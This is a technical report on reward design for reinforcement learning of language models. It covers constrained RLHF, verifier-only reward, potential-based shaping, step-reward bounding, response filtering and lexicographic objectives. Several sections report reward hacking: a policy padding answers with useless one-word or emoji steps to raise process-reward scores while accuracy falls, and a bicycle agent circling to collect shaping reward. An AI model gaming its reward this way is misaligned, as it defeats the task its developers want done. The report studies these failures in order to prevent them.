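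HEPO's constraint also becomes weaker as the dense reward gets worse. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on learned scores alone, and it ended with zero accuracy. If HEPO's companion did as badly, any policy would satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier would fall to zero as soon as the main policy had some success, leaving the plain sum J(π) + H(π). EIPO's constraint is weak when the verifier gives too little to learn from, because its companion then performs poorly. A developer who is unsure which problem will occur could compare the policy with the better of the two companions, but this would require training a third model.

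### Limiting the learned score itself

A constraint can also apply to the learned score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied one to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, using one proxy reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching that reply's intent. They used an average of other text measures in place of human judgement.

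As each proxy rose, this average first rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point the *proxy point*. Their best method keeps the policy π as close as possible to the original model π_0, on condition that each proxy's average value V_i reaches its proxy point θ_i and stays there:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) = \theta_i$$

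Each proxy has its own multiplier. While the proxy is below its threshold, the multiplier rises, and the policy gets more reward for increasing the proxy. Above the threshold, the multiplier falls and can become negative, in which case the policy loses reward for increasing the proxy further.

Over five training runs, this method scored higher than PPO with tuned fixed weights, and it remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. However, setting the thresholds 10% too low or too high gave worse results. Choosing each proxy's threshold separately also gave the wrong values, because the two proxies were correlated.

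Finding the thresholds requires some access to the true measure of quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues describe as a weakness of every method they tried. They needed either ten preliminary runs or one longer run that searched for the thresholds during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the method for comparison and still had to train policies without a drift penalty to see where quality began to fall. A developer with a verifier can find that point during ordinary training by tracking the pass rate. Capping the learned score there would limit proxy exploitation, but it wouldn't guarantee any particular success rate.

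Later methods mostly use constraints for safety. Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, maximises a learned helpfulness reward while keeping the average of a learned harm score below a limit. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) instead makes correctness the objective. Its method, DAPO-V, trains models that interpret images and sets a limit on the risk of hallucinations that people find hard to check. On all three models tested, it improved accuracy on these hallucinations more than the other training methods did.

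Putting correctness in the objective doesn't give it priority. DAPO-V's multiplier keeps rising while the risk is over budget, and once it is large enough, training will reduce the risk even if that lowers correctness. EIPO and HEPO protect success by putting it in the constraint. A method that combines a verifier with a learned score can do the same by requiring a minimum success rate. Requiring a minimum learned score instead could reduce success.

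### Costs of schedules and constraints

A decay schedule needs a switching time. Zhao and colleagues chose theirs after seeing the curves from the fixed-weight run, which had already gone wrong. A developer could instead start the decay when the pass rate stops rising while the learned score continues to climb. That rule doesn't require a failed run first, but it reacts only after proxy exploitation has begun.

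EIPO and HEPO need a companion policy, and Lee and colleagues expect the memory for a second policy to discourage the use of HEPO with large language models. A fixed target removes the need for one. For example, the developer could borrow the tolerance from goal programming and require the pass rate to stay within one percentage point of the best value so far. But this target doesn't measure what the policy could have achieved without the learned score, so the score may still hold the policy back while the constraint is satisfied.

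The multiplier is also updated from noisy measurements. If two policies each produce 128 independent responses and both succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is about 6 percentage points. A policy that is 2 points better will appear to be worse roughly a third of the time, and the multiplier will move in the wrong direction. Averaging over ten batches reduces the error to about 2 points, but the policy can then exploit the learned score for several updates before the multiplier responds. DAPO-V uses a running average of this kind. Moskovitz and colleagues found that a network's early predictions of future reward were too inaccurate to guide the multiplier, so they used the rewards the policy received instead.

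Even with exact measurements, the policy and multiplier can keep overshooting each other. The standard guarantees apply to the average of all the policies during training, while a developer normally releases the last one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't a practical way round this. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the constraint is broken. For a target success rate c, the corresponding objective would be

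$$\max_{\pi}\; H(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; c - J(\pi)\big)$$

where λ is now the fixed weight of the penalty. There is no multiplier left to oscillate, but the developer must again choose a weight, and one that is too small will let the policy settle below the target. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multiplier and changes the updates so that the last policy converges too.

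A developer can also require more certainty before treating a constraint as satisfied. HC-RLHF, a successor to Safe RLHF, replaces the limit on average harm with a limit that must hold with high probability. For the two policies above, a 95% standard would require a measured lead of about 10 percentage points. If the multiplier were updated using that stricter test, it would keep rising until the policy achieved that lead, and the learned score would count for less as the multiplier rose.

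## The case for keeping the learned score out of the objective

Schedules and constraints limit the damage from a learned score but still reward the policy for raising it. A developer can instead remove that reward, most simply by training on the verifier's marks alone. A developer can also keep the learned model without making its score a second goal, by using it to divide credit among the steps of a response or to choose which responses to train on.

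### Outcome reward alone

The best-known case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes its training. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model. Programs checked whether the final answer and format were correct, and nothing scored the reasoning that led to the answer. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question many times and only its most common answer counted.

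DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero because the model can learn to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra computation. Process reward models have further problems, since it is often unclear what counts as a step in general reasoning, people can't label the correctness of enough steps, and automatic labels may be unreliable.

According to the supplement to the Nature article, a partial response is a poor guide to the final reward when responses are long, because a model that checks and revises its work may later contradict what it wrote at first. The supplement uses this as an argument against PPO's value network, which has to predict reward from partial responses. The argument applies equally to a PRM that estimates whether a step will lead to the right answer.

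R1-Zero shows that outcome rewards alone can produce large gains when the base model already solves some of the problems. Its success doesn't show whether adding a learned score would have helped. R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. In the last stage of reinforcement learning for the final R1, DeepSeek brought back a reward model to improve helpfulness and harmlessness, for which it had no verifier. That stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 62.1% to 87.6%, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

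Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who thought R1 might have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning on language models that year. The open recipe DAPO also rewards final accuracy, with a penalty for overlong responses, and avoids reward models because of reward hacking. Tulu 3 had already recommended leaving the reward model's scores out of training on verifiable tasks.

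Gao, Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with and without a learned model that predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Accuracy was 30.57% with the prediction and 30.58% without it. They suggest that the prediction adds nothing when training already has the true verdict. This explanation doesn't cover step scores, which contain information that a single verdict lacks.

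### Rewarding changes in the score

*Potential-based shaping* uses step scores without changing which policy is best. In text generation, a *state* is the prompt plus everything written so far. A *potential* Φ gives each state a number, such as a PRM's estimate of the chance that it will lead to a correct answer. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

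A discount γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a step earns exactly the change in potential.

An early failure shows why subtracting the old potential matters. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

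Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assigned each state a number called its potential. They defined F as the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state, and proved that adding F to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that no other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, guarantees this in every environment. For tasks that end, the theorem requires the final state's potential to be zero.

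The proof for such tasks takes one line. Let a response pass through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Its shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel. If Φ(s_N) = 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state is the prompt, so shaping subtracts the same amount from the reward of every response to that prompt and shifts every policy's average reward equally. With γ = 1 and a pass-or-fail verdict, the shaped reward ranks policies by success rate alone. Shaping therefore gives the verdict priority at the policy level with no weight to tune, at least in the objective.

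Suppose the PRM scores a solution to the fraction problem at 0.4 after the equation and 0.7 after the cross-multiplication. The potentials are then 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0. The last is set to zero because the response has ended.

| Step | Potential after it | Shaping reward | Raw step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the equation | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cross-multiply | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| State the answer | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
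| Total | | 0 | 1.1 |

If the policy repeats the second step ten times and the PRM scores each copy at 0.7, the raw total grows from 1.1 to 8.1. The shaping total stays at 0, because each copy leaves the potential unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "loop immunity", because a path that returns to the same state gains nothing. A text never returns to the same state, because the state includes all the earlier words, so repetition could still raise the PRM's score. If it does, the final step subtracts whatever the earlier steps gained.

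Less carefully designed bonuses lack this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated step bonuses can favour longer runs, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which run is best.

### Why the final potential must be zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what happens when the final potential isn't zero. An agent can finish in a state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, or in one with reward 100 and potential 10. If it starts from a potential of 0, the first ending is worth 1,000γ after shaping and the second is worth 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above about 0.1.

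The condition is easy to miss because the theory often treats a finished task as continuing forever in its final state. With γ below 1, the agent then receives γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N) at every later step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term. In language model training, the episode ends at the last token, so the leftover term is not cancelled.

Grześ concludes that the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A response that runs out of tokens therefore needs a final potential of zero, however high the PRM scored its last step. If the developer uses the PRM's final score instead, and γ is 1, the total reward becomes the verdict plus that score, minus a constant. This puts the learned score back in the objective, as part of a weighted sum in which it counts as much as the verdict.

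### Credit for single steps

When the final potential is zero, shaping has no effect on algorithms that compare whole responses. It subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from the total reward of every response to a prompt. This cancels in GRPO, so the advantages are the same as with outcome reward alone, and they are still all zero when every response in a group fails. Shaping can therefore help only by giving different credit to different steps.

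Suppose training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. With γ = 1, that sum is v − Φ(s), where v is the verdict and s is the state before the step. In the example above, the three steps get 1, 0.6 and 0.3 if the answer is right, and 0, −0.4 and −0.7 if it is wrong. The last step gets the largest penalty for a wrong answer because the solution looked most promising just before it.

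Dividing credit this way doesn't change the average policy-gradient update, because it subtracts the potential before each step, and that number doesn't depend on what the policy does next. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a number a *baseline*. If the PRM's estimates are good, the baseline makes updates less noisy, so the policy needs fewer attempts to learn. But the average update is still zero for a problem the policy never solves.

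A developer can get a stronger signal by crediting each step with only its own change in potential. Writing the equation would then earn +0.4 whatever came later. This rewards promising steps even in failed attempts, but the deduction at the end no longer counts against the steps that earned the potential. A policy can therefore gain from steps that the PRM overrates, and the theorem no longer rules out proxy exploitation.

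Some algorithms learn Q-values, which are estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for these algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as setting the initial estimates according to the potential. An accurate potential therefore gives the algorithm better initial estimates. A bad one can slow learning and waste exploration even though the best policy is unchanged, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). Shaping also brought no gain over the task reward in Lee, Hong and Agrawal's robot-control tests.

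### Testing claims of invariance

Several recent methods for language models appeal to Ng and colleagues' theorem. The most ambitious claim is in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. They trained a reward model to compare pairs of reasoning traces that all reached correct answers, and then used its score m in the gated reward

$$r = v\,\big(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma(m)\big)$$

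where σ squashes the score to between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. They state that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as the verdict v alone.

Gating the learned score on correctness can still change which policies are optimal. Suppose a prompt has two correct responses, with squashed scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Under the verdict alone, both earn 1, so any policy that gives only these two responses is optimal, whatever the mix. Under the gated reward, they earn 0.98 and 0.82, so only a policy that always gives the first is optimal.

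The error comes from the final state. Zhang and colleagues define the potential as the verdict multiplied by the learned score. Adding up its changes leaves the score of the finished response, which is the bonus they want but also the term that the theorem requires to be zero. Setting it to zero would restore the guarantee, but GRPO would then cancel whatever bonus remained. Their potential also depends on the final verdict, so it isn't a function of the text written so far.

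A weaker claim is true. If the policy can learn to answer every prompt correctly every time, the best policy under this gate does so, because a correct response earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0. Real policies usually fall short of that, but the method still raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 2.0 to 3.8 points over the verifier alone across three models. This result supports gating independently of the theorem.

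Other authors are more careful. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) sets the final potential to zero and notes that the discount in the shaping term must match the one applied to the reward. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, proves the theorem with the right condition but doesn't claim the guarantee for its own method. The method applies the shaping term to whole responses and then normalises the result within the group, so it departs from the step-by-step form the proof covers.

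*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also treats shaping as a guide to good step rewards and makes no formal claim. One reason it gives is that it can't assume access to the true value of each state. The shaping theorem doesn't require the true value, though. If the reward has the right form, any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, and its accuracy affects only the speed of learning.

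*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential changes together with the policy. The two claims seem reconcilable, because the terms in the telescoping sum cancel as long as the number added on reaching a state is the same number subtracted on leaving it. A developer can ensure this by scoring each response with a single frozen copy of the PRM and updating the copy only between batches.

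### Bounding the step rewards with Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO without such cancellation, adding a PRM's score at every step to the reward for a correct answer. In their main settings, a correct answer earned 5 and each step up to 1, so six steps with near-perfect scores could earn more than a correct answer. The policy learned to write large numbers of short, useless steps, some with only a single word or an emoji. One such response earned 146. After one pass through the training data, accuracy had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%.

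They proposed two ways to prevent this. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each step's score p_k and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, step scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 become −0.1, 0 and 0. Extra steps can therefore never raise the total, and steps that score below the threshold lower it. Because Clip sets no lower limit on the total, a policy might avoid penalties by writing fewer steps.

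*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a response with K steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ p_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The same three scores become −0.3, +0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.4, the score of the first step. More steps can't increase this total, and it can't exceed 1.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it takes differences in the opposite direction and their sum isn't constant, so a higher-scoring first step increases the total reward. The learned score also affects later steps, because PPO credits each step with the rewards that follow it. For every step except the last, these rewards add up to the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. Each of these steps therefore still benefits from a high score of its own, but no longer from the scores of later steps.

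The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Greedy answers use the most likely token at each step, while sampled answers include some randomness.

| Training reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Outcome only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Outcome and raw PRM score, early in training | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Outcome and Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
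| Outcome and Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Both methods prevented the collapse but added little to outcome reward. Across six models, the combination changed greedy accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with outcome reward alone, with an average gain of 0.4. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, and most of these differences could be chance. The gains for sampled answers are more convincing, because they averaged 1.2 points and were positive for all six models. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of six gains would be 1 in 64.

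In the paper's largest improvement, sampled accuracy for one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 52.8% to 81.2%, but outcome reward alone raised it to about 80%, so the PRM contributed little. These results are a good argument for bounding step rewards when a developer uses them, but only a modest argument for using them at all.

### Choosing which responses to train on

A PRM can also influence training without contributing any reward. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use one to filter responses. Their method, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), produces more responses than it needs and trains on the ones that remain after filtering:

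1. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the verifier marks each one right or wrong.
2. The PRM scores every step. PROF averages the scores for each response and subtracts a penalty if the response has only one step or too many.
3. PROF decides how many correct and wrong responses to keep, out of a total of m, making the two numbers as equal as possible. With ten correct and six wrong responses and m = 8, it keeps four of each.
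4. It keeps the correct responses with the highest averages. One version, PROF-POS, chooses the wrong responses at random, while another, PROF-BOTH, also uses the PRM for them.
5. GRPO computes advantages from the verdicts of the kept responses alone.

The paper is inconsistent about which wrong responses PROF-BOTH keeps, an ambiguity that PROF-POS avoids. The abstract says it keeps those with weak reasoning, which would avoid discouraging sound steps that precede a mistake. But the formula reverses the sign of the average for wrong responses and keeps the lowest values, which belong to the responses the PRM scored highest.

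Ye, Yu and colleagues compared both versions with outcome reward alone and with a blend that adds the average PRM score to the verdict. The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks, with 16 answers per question.

| Model | Outcome only (%) | Blend (%) | PROF-POS (%) | PROF-BOTH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
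| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

On all three models, PROF-POS did better than outcome reward and the blend did worse. As described, the blend couldn't rank a wrong answer above a correct one, because it added the PRM's average score, weighted by 0.8, to a verdict of +1 or −1. It still led the policy to write longer and more repetitive responses. Averaging the step scores doesn't prevent this, because adding easy steps with high scores raises the average.

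Some of PROF's advantage could come from generating extra responses or from balancing right and wrong ones more evenly. Random filtering with the same balance did only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, so balance explains little. Extra responses matter more. In a test with RAFT++, an algorithm that trains only on correct responses, going from four responses to eight raised the average score from 35.3 to 37.8, while generating eight and letting PROF keep four raised it to 39.3. PROF also did better than GRPO with the same estimated amount of computation.

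PROF is designed to remove correct answers that rest on bad reasoning, which no verifier of final answers can detect. In about 2,000 samples from the 7-billion-parameter base model, Anthropic's Claude judged that 26.28% of the correct responses had flawed reasoning. Removing the half with the lowest PRM scores eliminated 65.88% of the flawed responses, compared with the 50% expected from removing half at random. This reduced the flawed share from 26% to about 18%, but it also discarded about 44% of the sound responses.

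After training, Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct test responses from the GRPO model and 6% of those from the PROF model. If the test problems were about as hard as those in the earlier samples, training on outcome reward alone removed most of the flaws that concerned Ye, Yu and colleagues. They note that Claude's judgements can't fully replace careful human review.

### Whether a policy can exploit the filter

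Using a process reward model (PRM) to filter responses limits its influence more than using its score as a reward. The PRM can't make training reinforce a wrong answer, and it can't cause an update by itself when all the responses to a prompt have the same verdict. A response that the filter would keep anyway gains nothing from a higher score.

But discarding a response affects the update in much the same way as giving it an advantage of zero. Suppose a group has two wrong responses and six correct ones with PRM averages of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and PROF keeps four. The correct responses at 0.9 and 0.8 each get an advantage of +1, the two wrong ones get −1, and the other four correct responses have no effect. Training therefore favours the correct responses that the PRM scores highest. If the PRM overrates long explanations, the filter keeps the longest correct responses, and it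 continues to do so as the whole group grows longer.

This could reduce accuracy indirectly, for example if longer responses reached the token limit before giving an answer. PROF's penalty for too many steps partly guards against that. Ye, Yu and colleagues report that response length stayed under control, but warn that the filter may amplify a PRM's biases by discarding valid but unfamiliar solutions.

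Selection alone can cause proxy exploitation. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model only to pick the best of many responses, without training the policy on its scores, true quality also rose at first and then fell as the number of responses grew. PROF should be safer because, unlike their method, it uses a verifier, and it usually keeps a large fraction of the correct responses instead of only one. However, PROF repeats its selection at every update, each time starting from a policy shaped by earlier rounds.

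PROF worked about as well with a weaker PRM, which suggests that the filter doesn't need a very accurate one. On the larger Qwen model, PROF-POS averaged 51.0% with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, compared with 50.6% with the 7-billion one. A better test for exploitation would be to train for several times as long, as Pronesti and colleagues did with G3PO, and check whether the average PRM score keeps rising after accuracy has stopped improving.

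## Does putting correct answers first protect the success rate?

Training can favor a policy that succeeds less often than another, even when the reward scores every correct response above every wrong one. Ranking, gating and filtering act on single responses, but a developer releases a policy and wants it to succeed as often as possible.

### How a worse policy can earn more

Suppose the reward is 1.5v + p, where the verdict v is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the learned score p lies between 0 and 1. A correct response earns at least 1.5 and a wrong one at most 1, so this reward satisfies response-level priority.

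| Policy | Success rate | Average learned score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 0.4 | 1.20 + 0.4 = 1.60 |
| Y | 70% | 0.6 | 1.05 + 0.6 = 1.65 |

Policy-gradient methods maximise the average reward, as the survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, so training favours Y. Over 100 problems, Y succeeds on ten fewer than X, which lowers its total reward by 15, but its learned scores are 0.2 higher on average, which raises it by 20. Response-level priority stops a high learned score from outweighing a failure within one comparison, but many small gains on other problems can still outweigh that failure.

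The conflict can arise because the same parameters produce every response. A habit of writing longer explanations, for example, might raise the learned score on easy problems but make the policy run out of tokens on hard ones. If a policy could choose its response to each prompt separately, this conflict would disappear, because the best policy would give a correct response wherever it could and use the learned score only to choose among correct ones. Chance can also create a conflict, because an agent has to commit to a plan before it knows whether the plan will work.

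### The largest possible loss

Two short derivations, derived for this report, show how far the success rate can fall. Both assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward. Let J be a policy's success rate and P its average learned score. Stars mark the policy with the best achievable success rate, and hats mark the policy that training finds.

Under the reward wv + p, the policy that training finds must earn at least as much as the most successful one:

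$$w\hat{J} + \hat{P} \ge wJ^* + P^* \quad\Rightarrow\quad J^* - \hat{J} \le \frac{\hat{P} - P^*}{w} \le \frac{1}{w}$$

With w = 1.5, the success rate can therefore fall by up to 67 percentage points. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time with learned scores of 0 earns an average reward of 1.20, while one that succeeds 14% of the time with learned scores of 1 earns 1.21. Any w above 1 ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, but limiting the drop in success rate to one percentage point requires a w of at least 100.

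Under the gate v(1 + bp), a correct response earns between 1 and 1 + b, and a wrong one earns nothing. A policy's average reward therefore lies between J and (1 + b)J, so

$$(1 + b)\hat{J} \ge J^* \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{J} \ge \frac{J^*}{1 + b}$$

The table gives the lowest success rate that each rule allows.

| Reward | Best achievable 80% | Best achievable 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5v + p | 13.3% | 0% |
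| 4v + p | 55% | 0% |
| 100v + p | 79% | 4% |
| v(1 + p) | 40% | 2.5% |
| v(1 + 0.25p) | 64% | 4% |
| v(1 + 0.01p) | 79.2% | 4.95% |

The reward 4v + p is five times the weighted sum 0.8v + 0.2p. The gate protects the success rate on hard problems better than a sum does, because its maximum possible loss shrinks as the best achievable success rate falls, while a sum's stays at a fixed number of percentage points.

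The gate with b = 0.25 is the one Zhang, Li and colleagues used, up to a constant factor. Under this gate, a policy that is right only 90% of the time can rank above one that is always right, if the always-right policy has very low learned scores. The top-ranked policy is guaranteed to be always right only if such a policy exists and the policy can choose each response separately.

These are worst cases, and real losses can be much smaller. In Pronesti and colleagues' longer run, the higher PRM scores could have offset a fall of up to 26 points in accuracy under the equally weighted sum, but accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Both bounds apply to the average over all prompts, so success on one kind of problem can fall by more than the bound if it rises on another.

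### Why ranks need a separate analysis

The bounds don't carry over to GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, or to G3PO, which uses only their order. Under both methods, a response's advantage depends on which other responses the policy happened to produce, so training doesn't maximise the average of any fixed reward.

Under G3PO's formula, a response's expected advantage works out to 2 − 4q, where q is the probability that another response from the current policy ranks above it, with ties counting half. The update therefore favours the responses that most often outrank the policy's other responses, however narrow the margin.

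Suppose X succeeds on a prompt 80% of the time and Y 70%, independently, and Y's learned score is 0.001 higher whenever their verdicts match. An X response ranks above a Y response only when X is right and Y is wrong, which happens 24% of the time. A Y response in a group otherwise made up of X's responses therefore gets an expected advantage of +1.04. Under 1.5v + p, a 0.001 gain in the learned score would be far too small to make up for a ten-point drop in success rate.

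Repeated comparisons make this worse. By the same calculation, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time can win 52% of comparisons with one that succeeds 80% of the time. A policy that never succeeds can then win 60% of comparisons with the 40% policy, so ranking alone does not guarantee a minimum success rate. These results again require the learned score to conflict with success as much as possible, and G3PO lost only half a point of accuracy in the longer run.

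### Ordering policies instead of responses

*Lexicographic reinforcement learning* applies the priority order to policies' average rewards. An early example is *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998), which describes a hungry donkey between two plates of food. While the donkey eats from one plate, someone may steal the other. Gabor and colleagues compare policies first by how much the donkey eats, ignoring anything beyond what it needs to survive, and then by how few plates are stolen. Without this cut-off, policies would rarely tie on food, so the number of stolen plates would rarely matter.

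One experiment tested a strict order on tic-tac-toe, where the main goal was to avoid losing and the lesser goal was to finish quickly. Against opponents that made some random moves, the learner with both goals avoided losing in 96% to 100% of the game endings it could reach, compared with 74% to 76% for a learner with only the main goal. But the extra goal helped mostly by making untried moves look attractive, and the learner with only the main goal did about as well when it used a standard exploration method.

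*EvoIdeator* cites this work to support its own "lexicographic" reward for scientific ideas. That reward scores each idea separately and training averages the scores, so it wouldn't give policy-level priority even if its formula ordered the ideas correctly.

A single numerical reward for each response may not be enough to give the success rate strict priority. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) studied preferences that include one outcome so bad that no benefit justifies any increase in its probability. They proved that such preferences compare policies first by the probability of avoiding that outcome, and then by the expected value of the other outcomes. If the bad outcome is failing the task, this gives the success rate policy-level priority. They also showed that, in general, assigning each outcome one number and averaging cannot represent these preferences.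 They add that one number may be enough in a known, fixed environment, and that there may be few practical problems in which every trade-off is unacceptable.

### Algorithms with tolerances

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the goal through nested sets of policies. For a verdict and a learned score, the first set contains every policy whose success rate is close enough to the best:

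$$\Pi_1 = \{\pi : J^* - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon\}$$

The developer then wants the policy in this set with the highest average learned score. If the only options are X and Y, the developer chooses X when the tolerance ε is one percentage point and Y when it is ten. Skalse and colleagues suggest using extra rewards in this way to guide learning without sacrificing the main objective, which is what many developers want from a learned score.

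Their *value-based* algorithm estimates a separate Q-value for each action and each reward. In each state, it keeps the actions whose Q-value for the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the best, then chooses among them by their Q-value for the second. They prove that it converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink suitably. The proof also requires that future rewards are discounted or that every attempt eventually ends.

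The theorem also requires τ to be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' Q-values in the same state. The paper calls this condition strong because a developer can't generally know that difference in advance. Taken literally, the condition also rules out ties, since a tie makes the smallest difference zero and leaves no valid τ. But without ties, the first reward settles every choice and the second has no effect. The intended bound is presumably the smallest nonzero difference, since the paper's appendix discusses actions that tie.

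For larger tolerances, they prove that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. The bound divides by 1 − γ because the agent can give up τ at every step. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 1, which is the whole range of a success rate. Without discounting, the same argument gives a bound of τ times the number of steps, so a tolerance of 0.002 on each of 500 tokens also allows a loss of up to 1.

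Their *policy-gradient* algorithm applies the tolerance to the whole policy. It maximises the second reward while requiring the first to stay within τ of the level it has reached. It enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier, as EIPO does. Both rewards train the policy at once, but at different speeds. The algorithm inherits the convergence guarantees of the method it builds on. For a version of PPO, these assume two-layer networks, and the remaining error vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide. The guarantees do not cover the success rate during training.

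Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithms on three simulated tasks with safety as the first objective, using ten runs each. On a pole-balancing task, the value-based algorithm stayed fairly safe and earned about as much reward as methods without safety constraints. On a grid with unsafe squares, it was the safest algorithm but earned no reward. Random moves pushed the agent off course 10% of the time, so approaching the goal probably added a little risk, and strict priority rules out any added risk, however large the reward. On the same grid, the policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.

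At a busy road junction, every method crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, but the agents still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. If a verifier came first, failing gracefully would mean optimising the learned score while almost every response fails, which helps only if the learned score leads towards success.

### Why ordinary value updates fail with thresholds

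Many algorithms learn values through the *Bellman equation*, which sets an action's value equal to its immediate reward plus the value of acting as well as possible afterwards. Strict priority doesn't interfere with this. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that in finite problems with suitable discounting, a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always takes the lexicographically best action.

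Thresholds and tolerances do interfere with the main objective. They let the agent choose an action that is only good enough for the main objective because it does better on the lesser one. The usual update is still calculated as if the agent will go on to choose the best actions for the main objective, so it overestimates how often actions lead to success.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) demonstrates the problem with a small maze. The main objective is to reach a goal, which gives a reward of 1, and the secondary objective is to avoid bad squares. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a bad square, while a safe detour takes four. If an action needs a value of at least 1 to count as good enough, only the final move qualifies under discounting, so everywhere else the agent ignores the bad squares and takes the direct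 route. Without discounting, every action has a value of 1 because the agent could still reach the goal later, so nothing requires the agent to ever reach it.

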